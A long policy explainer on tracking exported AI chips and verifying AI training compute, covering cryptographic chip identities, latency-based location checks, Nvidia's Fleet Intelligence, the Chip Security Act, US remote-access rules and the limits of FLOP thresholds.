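Waiting for a check can cost much more than the check itself. If a $28,400 chip has a useful life of four years, a month in a warehouse wastes about $590 of its value, nearly 250 times the $2.40 for an inspection at a large site. With medicine, a delay may harm the patient, which is why regulators postponed strict enforcement.

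Lost sales could also cost more than the inspection. If one chip buyer in 1,000 went elsewhere because of tracking, the seller would lose about $28 of revenue for every chip it would otherwise have sold. Some of those lost sales would be to smugglers, which the policy is meant to prevent. But legitimate buyers may also object, because location records would show where a cloud company is expanding and how quickly.

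The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says chip companies would run the checks themselves and tell the government only after confirming a diversion. That limits what officials learn, but the chipmaker would still know where its customers keep their chips. Some of Nvidia's largest customers design competing chips, so they may be uneasy about Nvidia having this information.

Fixed costs favour large firms. Companies with less than $100 million in revenue that answered the 2014 minerals survey spent an average of $190,333, according to MSCI's *SEC's Conflict Minerals Rule Cost $709.7 Million* (2014). For a company with $50 million in revenue, that would be 0.4% of revenue. For NAM's large member, the share would have been 0.02% if its revenue was $10 billion.

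Customer checks on chip buyers could also cost small sellers more per chip than large ones. Suppose the checks cost each seller $97,000 a year, the current estimate for a minerals filing. A distributor that sells 10,000 chips would pay about $10 per chip, while a reseller that sells 100 would pay $970, or 3.4% of the chip's price. Congress could exempt small resellers, as the FDA has exempted small pharmacies. But shell companies that smuggle chips often buy from small resellers, so an exemption would leave one of the main smuggling routes open.

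## Can AI chips be tracked after they are sold?

AI chips can be tracked after they are sold if the buyer keeps them connected to a network. A cryptographic check can identify the chip that is replying, and a fast enough reply can rule out that the chip is in China. But a smuggler can unplug the chip, and then the record shows only that it is missing. The seller can use that information to stop supplying the buyer, but not to recover the chip.

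### An identity stored in the silicon

In the usual design, the chipmaker gives each chip a secret key during manufacture. The key is a long random number stored in the silicon, and it never leaves the chip. The chipmaker keeps a matching public key in a database, next to the chip's serial number.

To check a chip, an inspector's computer sends it a new random number. The chip signs this number with its secret key, and the computer uses the public key to confirm that the signature came from that chip. The random number has to be different every time, or a smuggler could record a reply and play it back later.

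Moving labels from one server to another doesn't defeat this check. The replica servers in the Super Micro case allegedly carried genuine labels, but they would fail because a replica has no key to sign with. A working server with another server's labels would fail too. The check is also stronger than the serial numbers on medicine, which anyone with a printer can copy onto 1,000 fake boxes.

Someone could still extract a chip's key with laboratory equipment or through a design flaw. An attacker who opens chips in a laboratory has to repeat the work for each key. A flaw that software can exploit is much worse, because it could expose the keys of every chip of that model. A factory employee could also copy keys before the chips ship.

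### Who would keep the registry

Identifying a chip is useful only if someone knows who is supposed to have it. Nvidia often doesn't know this when it sells a chip. Jensen Huang told senators that the company sells chips to computer makers, which build them into systems and supply these to data centres and cloud providers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026).

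A registry would therefore need entries from several companies. The chipmaker would register the chip, the computer maker would record which server contains it and who bought that server, and the buyer would record the address where it installed the server. As with GS1's cases on a pallet on a truck, if one company leaves out its link, the others' records no longer lead to the chip.

The United States has no registry of AI chips, but Congress is considering one. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would let the Commerce Department keep a record of every exported AI chip, including its location and current user. Commerce could demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards, distributes or exports the chips. It would not have to create the record, and the amendment leaves open who else could see it.

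Giving companies some access to the registry would help. A buyer of second-hand chips needs to know whether the seller is the registered owner and whether anyone has reported the chips missing, but not where the seller's other chips are.

The buyer and seller could both confirm each resale, with the seller remaining responsible until the buyer accepts. That would give sellers a reason to file promptly. It wouldn't stop a shell company from accepting the chips. The Tampa property company, which had completed no property deals, could still have filled in a registration form. Somebody would therefore have to check that the new owner exists and has room for the chips.

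Ordinary repairs can also make a registry wrong. A technician may move a working chip from a broken server into another one, and a registry that lists only servers would not show the move. Software that reads each chip's identity whenever a server starts can update the registry, so the technician doesn't have to remember to do it.

Scrapping is the easiest part to abuse. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and 5% fail each year. An owner who reports 800 dead chips instead of 500 can sell the other 300, worth about $8.5 million at the $28,400 per chip estimated earlier. An auditor might find 800 plausible, just as ITSCI can accept a mine's inflated output as plausible. Requiring owners to return dead chips to the manufacturer would close this gap, since the manufacturer could examine each one. The registry should also flag a scrapped chip that comes back online, much as the European medicine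 databases raise an alarm when someone tries to use a deactivated code.

### Timing the reply

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose that a trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a random number and receives the signed reply 10 milliseconds later. The signal had to travel both ways in that time, so

distance ≤ 200 km/ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is just under 2,000 km from Singapore, and the mainland is further. The chip therefore can't be in Hainan or on the mainland. Routing the messages through a relay in Malaysia wouldn't help a smuggler, because a relay can only delay a reply.

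A more cautious calculation uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because radio links can come close to it. A 10-millisecond round trip then puts the chip within 1,500 km, which still excludes China.

A slow reply doesn't by itself prove that a chip is far away. A chip just across the strait from Singapore might take 50 milliseconds to reply because the network is busy or the traffic takes a detour. The server can compensate for a busy network by sending repeated requests and keeping the fastest reply. If one reply in five is fast enough, 30 independent attempts have a 99.9% chance of producing at least one. If every message takes the same detour, repetition doesn't help, and the chip needs a closer server or a better connection.

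The time limit depends on how far the server is from China:

| Server location | Approximate distance to China | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Bangkok | 800 km | 8 ms | 5 ms |
| Hanoi | 140 km | 1.4 ms | 0.9 ms |

One server can't cover the whole region. Bangkok, where press reports place the buyer in the largest smuggling case, is about 1,400 km from Singapore. Even over a straight fibre, a reply from there would take 14 milliseconds. That exceeds the more cautious limit for a Singapore server, so Thailand would need its own server.

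The method may not work at all in northern Vietnam, because the time the chip takes to sign the message counts as travel time. At fibre speed, each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the chip's possible distance. If signing takes 2 milliseconds, a server in Hanoi couldn't show that even a chip in the next room was outside China. Subtracting the signing time would solve this only if nobody could make the chip, or a device with a copied key, sign faster. C4ADS found shipments diverted through Vietnam, so the gap matters in practice, and inspectors may have to visit sites in the north.

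The calculation also depends on the key staying secret. If a smuggler extracts it, a computer in Singapore can sign quickly on behalf of a chip in Shanghai. Even a correct result shows only where the chip is, so a Malaysian data centre that rents its chips to a Chinese company would pass every location check.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's open-source software Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025 as a free tool for customers with many chips, already does some of this. It shows customers where their chips are, monitors the condition of the hardware and uses cryptography to check its integrity (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). It uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications to judge whether chips are at an authorised site (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

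On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States. These are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Neoclouds will be able to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security audits them. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

The requirement covers companies like Megaspeed, as well as smugglers' fronts that pose as cloud providers. It doesn't obviously cover shell companies that buy small numbers of chips from resellers.

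Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the tool probably covers around 1% of the world's AI chips. (The comparison is rough, because one new chip can count as several H100-equivalents and the total includes other companies' chips.)

These 100,000 chips show that the software runs on real hardware at scale, but they provide much less evidence of its accuracy. Nvidia's announcement doesn't report how often the tool places a chip in the wrong country or fails to confirm one that is where it should be. Customers have so far used the tool by choice, mostly to manage their own equipment, so they have had little reason to fake a chip's location. A more informative trial would put chips in known locations and pay a capable team to make them appear somewhere else.

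The false alarm rate will matter a great deal, as it did for medicine. If 100,000 chips each have to confirm their location once a day, and 0.08% fail for innocent reasons (the current alert rate in the European medicine system), there will be 80 false alarms a day. But most innocent faults should be scattered across many sites or, like a power cut, short-lived. It would be much more suspicious if 2,000 chips at one address all stopped replying for three weeks.

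Some sellers would welcome the tool if it helped them get licences. The Commerce Department's November rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the US server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that the company would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that got its Malaysian customers approved. He also worried that the rules would slow sales to honest customers who had already passed background checks.

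### The Chip Security Act

On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The other two would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

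As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill or released its final text, which leaders expected to publish within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law if it stays in the bill.

The best available guide to its contents is the amendment that Huizenga offered in June. The final version may differ. Under the amendment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. It could choose from several kinds:

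- regular audits or inventories at the user's site
- regular statements from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks that use timed replies to a trusted server
- any other method that gives Commerce enough confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. That flexibility makes sense because the timing method depends so much on distance from China. But it also means the Act might not lead to much electronic tracking, since Commerce could comply by relying on audits and signed statements.

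The signed statements would be better than the certificates smugglers have used, because a US company that signs one must show that it keeps continuous control over the chips, including their repair and disposal. The company also has assets the government can seize if the statement is false, unlike most shell companies.

The deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law:

| Step | Deadline | If signed on 31 December 2026 |
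|---|---|---|
| Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Commerce publishes draft rules | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rules and the requirement itself | 1 year | 31 December 2027 |
| First review of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | 31 December 2028 |
| Commerce can require the stronger mechanisms from that review | 2 years after the review | End of 2030 |

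Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that these timeframes are far too long and urges people to press Commerce to act before the deadlines. Rehman has no legal background and read the version that a House committee passed in March, but the one-year deadline is the same in the June amendment. Company-1 allegedly bought $2.5 billion of servers in two years, so a year is long enough for a lot of smuggling.

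Rehman also argues that the bill should call for random inspections rather than "periodic" ones. The current wording allows Commerce to make surprise visits but doesn't require them. The previous inspections showed that a host who knows the date can prepare the warehouse.

The June amendment also weakens Commerce's duty to require reliable verification. Under the March version, Commerce had to require it "to the maximum extent practicable". Under the June amendment, it had to do so only to the extent consistent with its own recommendations to Congress, so a department that disliked tracking could limit what it had to require by recommending very little.

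Commerce would also be allowed, but not obliged, to make companies tell the Bureau of Industry and Security when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there is evidence of tampering. Companies would first get reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This is sensible if a network cable is broken, but a long grace period would also give smugglers time to resell the chips. If Commerce left out the reporting duty, a chipmaker could learn that 2,000 chips had gone missing and have no new obligation to tell the government.

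Under the amendment, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a "kill switch", physical changes to the hardware, or a geofence, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The amendment doesn't ban remote shutdown, so a chipmaker could still add a kill switch voluntarily. Commerce would also keep whatever other enforcement powers it already has.

None of the requirements apply to chips inside the United States. This leaves a gap for Chinese-owned companies there, some of which have reportedly sold or leased chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Such a company would have to add a tracking mechanism if it exported chips openly, but presumably would not add one if it shipped them secretly.

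### Is tracking technically feasible?

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, recalled that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". His account comes from an interview with MIT Technology Review, relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

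Foster's account is weak evidence on its own. He supports the bill, nobody from Nvidia put the statement in writing, and the company didn't respond to requests to confirm it. Nvidia's decision about two weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence is much better evidence, since a company is unlikely to impose software on its customers that it thinks can't work.

The industry association's word "untested" could still be right. Software can clearly locate chips when the customer wants them located, but nobody has publicly shown that the same software works when the customer could gain millions of dollars by fooling it.

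### New security holes and backdoors

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy has warned that the Act could create new vulnerabilities, because any program that communicates with an outside server gives hackers one more thing to attack. The worry is reasonable for data centres that hold valuable model weights.

The risk depends on what the program can do. A location check only needs to receive a random number and send back a signature, without reading the customer's data or accepting commands. Fleet Intelligence also monitors the condition of the hardware, so a narrower program would be safer. Open-source code helps because customers can examine it, though they can't as easily examine the firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip). The June amendment directs Commerce to prioritize reducing security and confidentiality risks when it develops stronger mechanisms, and doesn't direct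 it to require anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's security.

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 chip and pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A year later, Beijing denounced the plan to add the three chip measures to the defence bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

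A tracking program that only sends signed replies can't shut down a chip. But a foreign buyer has to trust that the chipmaker hasn't added other functions and won't add them in a later update. Leaving out a kill switch should make this easier to believe, but it also makes the control weaker.

If Chinese buyers avoid tracked chips, Nvidia's immediate loss would be limited. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China and earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips, some of which the Act may not cover. Losing buyers in India or the Gulf would be more serious. The amendment would let Commerce waive the tracking requirements if, among other conditions, the requirements put an undue burden on US competitiveness.

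### Privacy

The timing method need not reveal much about where cloud companies are expanding. A reply within 10 milliseconds shows only that a chip is within about 1,000 km of Singapore, which is too large an area to identify the building. The server could also discard the exact response time and store only whether the chip passed.

That level of detail is enough for the Act's main purpose. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three measures, wants a tag on exported chips that shows which *country* they go to.

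The registry is the greater threat to privacy because it would contain the address and user of every exported chip. Leaking it would reveal much more than leaking a list of passed checks, and thieves could use it to find the chips. US cloud companies might be able to submit signed statements instead of undergoing location checks, but Commerce could still ask them for the information in the registry. Under the amendment, Commerce is to work out how companies should share data securely and to allow flexibility in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad.

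### Chips that no rule reaches

Smugglers had brought hundreds of thousands of chips to China by the end of 2025, and the owners of those chips won't install tracking software. Owners of chips that are legally abroad could add Fleet Intelligence, since it is software, and the June amendment would require a mechanism whenever someone transferred the chips. But an owner who kept the chips might never have to add one.

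Chips sold before tracking begins will become a smaller problem over time. If the world's computing power doubles every year and tracking covers all new chips, untracked chips will make up half the total after one year and an eighth after three. They will also wear out. But delaying the rules would add to the number of untracked chips, since every chip sold before the rules take effect can stay untracked for the rest of its life.

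US tracking rules can't reach chips that Chinese companies design and make at home. Supporters of the Act can fairly respond that it is meant to stop smuggling of US chips, and that China's demand for smuggled chips suggests its own aren't yet an adequate substitute. The gap would be much more serious for an international agreement to limit total computing power, which would require China to put comparable identities in its own chips and let outsiders check them.

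### How much a smuggler could spend

Chips have two large advantages over the goods tracked by older schemes. A few companies design nearly all of them, and those companies can install the keys and make the first registry entry. Congo's minerals, by contrast, come from thousands of mines, and an official at each weighing point can enter a false origin. Chips are also so expensive that a visit to even a small site costs less than 1% of the price of the chips there.

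The high price also helps smugglers. Smuggled chips have sold for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which means a gross profit of about $14,000 to $28,000 on a $28,400 chip, or $34 million to $68 million on an order of 2,400 chips. A smuggler could use part of that profit to hire good engineers or bribe an employee with access to the keys.

The strength of a tracking system is best measured by the cost of defeating it per chip. Few smugglers will extract a key if it costs $50,000 each time, but if a software flaw lets them do it for $100, the system will stop only amateurs. The June amendment would make Commerce estimate the cost of defeating each method on a large scale, though the first estimate wouldn't be due for two years.

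Unplugging the chips takes almost no effort, but the buyer could lose its supplier. That matters to a regular customer, but not to a shell company that plans to place one order and disappear. If Company-1 spread its purchases evenly over 24 months, it bought about $100 million worth of servers each month, so noticing missing servers three months sooner could have prevented roughly $300 million in further sales.

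Inspectors could also use silent chips, as they use informants' tips, to decide which sites to visit. Even if three out of four silent sites had only a long-lasting network problem, visiting them would expose far more diversions than visiting sites at random.

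## Can a training run be traced?

A training run can be traced if its developer keeps honest records, but governments can't yet check those records independently. Outsiders can see a large data centre and estimate how much electricity it uses, but they generally can't tell whether its chips are training a model or answering users' questions.

A training run is harder to trace than a chip because a chip can carry a serial number for years, while a run is an event that ends. Afterward, only the model, bills, log files and saved copies of the weights remain. The chips keep no lasting trace of the run, since each new job overwrites their memory. An inspector who visits in March can count the chips but needs records to learn what they were used for in January.

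### Counting the operations

Regulators measure a run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The standard estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the total, N is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments the model trains on). For each token, the computer multiplies every parameter by some value and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

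A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP,

slightly more than Belfield's figure for GPT-4. On 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10^14 operations per second, this takes 6 million seconds, or about 69 days.

An inspector can't calculate this number from the finished model, because the weights file shows how many parameters the model has but not how many tokens the developer trained it on. Many models also use only some of their parameters for each token. If this one used 40 billion of its 200 billion, training it on the same data would take a fifth of the computation, or 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

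A second estimate, based on the hardware, multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. If the chips were busy for 138 days and the declared run accounts for only 69, the developer should be able to explain the rest. Failed attempts and small experiments are common innocent explanations. The hardware estimate is rough, though. If the inspector knows only that the chips ran at 30% to 50% of their peak speed, 69 days of running could amount to anywhere from 1.8 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

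### What developers have to report

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for violations (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order also required developers to report runs of that size to the federal government.

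The 69-day run would pass the EU threshold on day 29. A run on the same chips would take 289 days to pass the two state thresholds.

All these rules depend on the developer's own count. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the UK and the former US order all lacked an independent technical way to check whether a reported figure was accurate or whether a developer had declared every run. California and New York also leave the counting to developers.

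AI developers report their own training compute, much as companies write their own conflict minerals reports, but the likely errors are different. A phone maker often doesn't know which mine its tin came from, whereas an AI developer knows how much computing it used because it paid for it. A badly wrong compute figure is therefore more likely to be a lie. Many declared runs just below 10^25 FLOP, where extra duties begin, would be a warning sign, like the pollution readings in Gujarat that fell just under the legal limit. But a developer can also legally stop there to avoid those duties.

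### The US rule on remote access

Cloud companies could provide a second set of records, since they know how many rented chips a developer is using and for how long.

Until recently, US export controls didn't cover such rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was outside its regulations and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

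The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence if it later starts serving such companies.

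"Significant" means more than 12 million points on the bureau's performance scale. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 760 chips would take just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The limit therefore covers any site where a Chinese company could train a leading model in a reasonable time.

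The rule also counts the chips in "linked" data centres together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to work as a unified whole. This should stop a cloud company from splitting one large customer across its own connected sites. It's less clear whether the rule would treat unrelated cloud companies as linked just because they share a customer.

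Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one risk losing access to future exports. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are open to dispute. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January, so the details may change.

The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products in online shops or posts on social media. This exception could be hard to enforce. Alibaba runs online shops and also develops AI models, so a data centre can't tell whether the exception applies just from knowing that Alibaba is the customer. Somebody has to check what the chips are doing or trust what the customer says.

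A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The bureau thinks these countries pose a higher than normal risk of diversion, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt in return for reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Other buyers can no longer get chips with just a false certificate, because officials can examine the sale before the chips leave.

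The rule applies to rentals only indirectly, through the export or transfer of the chips. According to Tang (2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*), the House has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access itself.

A Chinese developer could still rent chips through a shell company in another country, just as smugglers have used shell companies to buy them. But a rental is easier to stop than a smuggled shipment, because the cloud company keeps the chips and can cut off a customer who turns out to have lied. The rule's larger limitation is that it identifies customers rather than training runs, so a data centre could know who all its customers are and still not know which of them had trained a model.

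### What outsiders can measure

Ansari rated how close various monitoring methods are to practical use:

| Evidence | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | How many chips a customer rented, and for how long | Usable now |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Who the customer is and who owns it | Near-term |
| Automatic classification of jobs | Whether a job looks like AI training | Usable now if the customer cooperates |
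| Power monitoring | Roughly how much computing a site could do | Usable now |
| Counters built into chips | How many operations each chip did | Needs research and development |

Ansari describes a proposal in which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, so a company might raise the first warning at 3.5 million. A customer who split the work evenly among five companies would use only 1.4 million at each and trigger no warning unless someone combined the records. Cloud records also don't cover developers that own their data centres, including some of the largest.

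Software can recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. In tests on ten types of model, it was 95% accurate, but nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who disguises the work. Detecting training also doesn't establish that the law requires a report, since thousands of small training jobs are lawful and need none.

Power use is better for ruling out a large training run than for detecting one. A site that never draws more than half a megawatt can run about 500 chips at one kilowatt each, and those chips would need 19 months to reach 10^25 FLOP. An inspector could reasonably give that site low priority, though the power cut-off would have to fall as chips became more efficient.

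The 10,000 chips in the 69-day run would draw 10 to 15 megawatts, depending on cooling. That much power is easy to notice, but the same chips could use a similar amount while serving chatbot users or simulating the climate. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as training. Purchase records have the same limitation, because an invoice for 10,000 chips shows what the buyer could do with them but not how they were used.

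Counting operations on the chip would be more direct. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but engineers designed them to find faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's firmware. A more secure design would use a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor the chip's work. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one such design could be ready in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari still rated on-chip counting as needing research and development, citing an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it and another four years before enough chips would have it.

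### Re-running part of the log

A verifier could also check a developer's records by repeating some of the work. Yonadav Shavit proposed such a system in 2023, and Scher and Thiergart include the idea in their methods for checking compliance with a treaty.

During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the weights and logs which data it used between one snapshot and the next. The chips sign a short fingerprint of each snapshot, so that anyone who later replaces a snapshot can be detected. The verifier then picks a few stretches of the log at random, repeats the training from the first snapshot of each, and compares the result with the next snapshot. Different hardware rounds numbers slightly differently, so the verifier has to allow small discrepancies. If the developer never did the logged work, the verifier's result should clearly differ from the saved snapshot.

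The time needed to check a run depends mostly on how often the developer saves a snapshot. Suppose 5% of the stretches between snapshots in the 69-day run's log are false. Re-running 60 random stretches gives a 95% chance of including at least one false one, by the same formula as for fake servers in a warehouse. If the developer saved 1,000 snapshots, each stretch covers about 100 minutes of work by 10,000 chips, and a verifier with 1,000 chips would need about six weeks to re-run 60 of them. With 100,000 snapshots, it would need about ten hours.

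Frequent snapshots take up a lot of storage, however. At two bytes per parameter, one snapshot of this model takes up 400 gigabytes, so 1,000 snapshots would take up 400 terabytes and 100,000 would take up 40,000 terabytes. In practice, each snapshot would be several times larger, because restarting a run exactly requires more than the weights.

The verifier should also time the work. A developer could log 100 minutes for a stretch of training that takes 80 and use the chips for something else in the remaining 20. The snapshots would all match, but over the whole run this would free 3.3 million chip-hours, nearly half of what a run of 10^25 FLOP needs.

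Developers are unlikely to hand their weights, code and data to a rival government. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose re-running the work in a data centre both sides trust, though they admit building one is "a tall order". A domestic regulator might find this easier, since a company already has to trust its own government with some secrets.

### Looking for a run that nobody declared

Re-running a log can't reveal a training run that has no log. Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting to rule out such runs.

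This becomes harder as a data centre grows. The unexplained chip-hours have to stay below the amount needed for a forbidden run, and that amount is a smaller share of a larger site's capacity:

| Chips at the site | Chip-hours in 90 days | Must explain, to rule out 10^25 FLOP | Must explain, to rule out 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 21.6 million | 68% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 216 million | 97% | 68% |
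| 1 million | 2.16 billion | 99.7% | 97% |

The zero means that 10,000 chips running at this speed can't reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The percentages would have to be higher if the chips could run faster, for example by using less precise numbers.

The accounts also have to carry over from one period to the next. If a site with 100,000 chips leaves 2% of its chip time unexplained, that is 4.3 million chip-hours per quarter, which is too little for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, but two such quarters would be enough.

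For chips that only serve users, Scher and Thiergart instead suggest limiting how much data can pass in and out of each group of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast connections inside it and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during a big training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the code. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology.

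### Spreading a run over many sites

Most of these methods assume the inspector knows which sites to check. Rahman simulated a well-funded developer who avoids large data centres and trains a model across many small sites connected by ordinary internet lines. The simulation suggests such a developer could pass the EU's threshold with hardware costing tens of millions of dollars. Training this way becomes less efficient as more sites join, and passing 10^26 FLOP would cost billions.

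The operation count overstates how good the resulting model would be. In the simulation, the 10^26 FLOP run produces a model about as good as one a single well-designed data centre could train with a fifth of the computation. Distributed training is therefore a more serious problem for low thresholds than for high ones.

These results extrapolate from published experiments on smaller runs, so they could be wrong in either direction. Rahman mostly assumed that performance would get worse beyond the sizes already tested. Improvements in the technique would make evasion cheaper.

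Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI and so might be inclined to stress how easily developers could evade weaker ones. But the simulation also exposes a weakness in the institute's own plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed banning runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitoring every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Rahman found that developers could break the ban using groups of chips at or below the monitoring threshold.

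Spreading out a run makes it harder to find but doesn't exempt it from existing laws, since their thresholds apply to the total. Rahman recommends registering groups of chips by their memory as well as their speed, tracking chips, examining company accounts and encouraging whistleblowers. These measures would still work on a scattered run, because the developer has to obtain chips and needs people to install and maintain them. A chip registry would therefore help regulators find runs they couldn't detect from satellite images or electricity bills.

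### Thresholds go out of date

Even an accurate count would become less useful over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2026 would take about 6 × 10^24 in 2030, which is below the EU's threshold.

Some strong models already fall below the legal compute thresholds. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and in 2025 they considered both close to the frontier. Rahman cites Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, which is well above the EU threshold but below the ones in California and New York.

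Meanwhile, the largest runs have kept growing. Ansari cites a doubling time of about six months, or a tenfold increase every 20 months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. Some researchers want the EU to raise its limit to 10^26 for this reason. That would spare ordinary models but also exempt efficient ones that may be just as capable as the models the law was meant to cover. The Commission can change the threshold, but the Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

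Developers also use a growing amount of computation after pretraining, the first stage of training. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes another six. If the 200-billion-parameter model produced 5 trillion tokens and learned from all of them, reinforcement learning would add 8 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer that had used 9 × 10^24 FLOP on pretraining would then be well over the EU threshold.

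The EU and California both require developers to count this later training. But it is harder for an outsider to estimate, because the number of attempts depends on choices that only the developer knows. Rahman adds that the later stages are easier than pretraining to spread over many sites.

Nothing that happens after a model's release counts toward a training threshold. A developer can often get better answers by letting a model work on a problem for longer or by running many copies at once. Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may have to cover such use. A developer can also get a capable model with little training by starting from somebody else's weights, and tracing that model then means identifying the one it came from.

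### Data centres and smelters

Large data centres, like smelters, are good places to check because they are few and busy, and their operators know what passes through them. But both also mix what passes through them. The same chips may serve a hundred customers in a month, and nothing in the finished weights identifies the chips that produced them.

Smelters are a more dependable chokepoint than large data centres, because nobody can use tin ore without smelting it, while a developer can avoid large data centres by accepting higher costs and a worse model. For a training run of 10^26 FLOP, those drawbacks are probably serious enough to make large data centres a good place to check. At 10^25 FLOP, a regulator that watched only large data centres could miss a developer determined to avoid detection.

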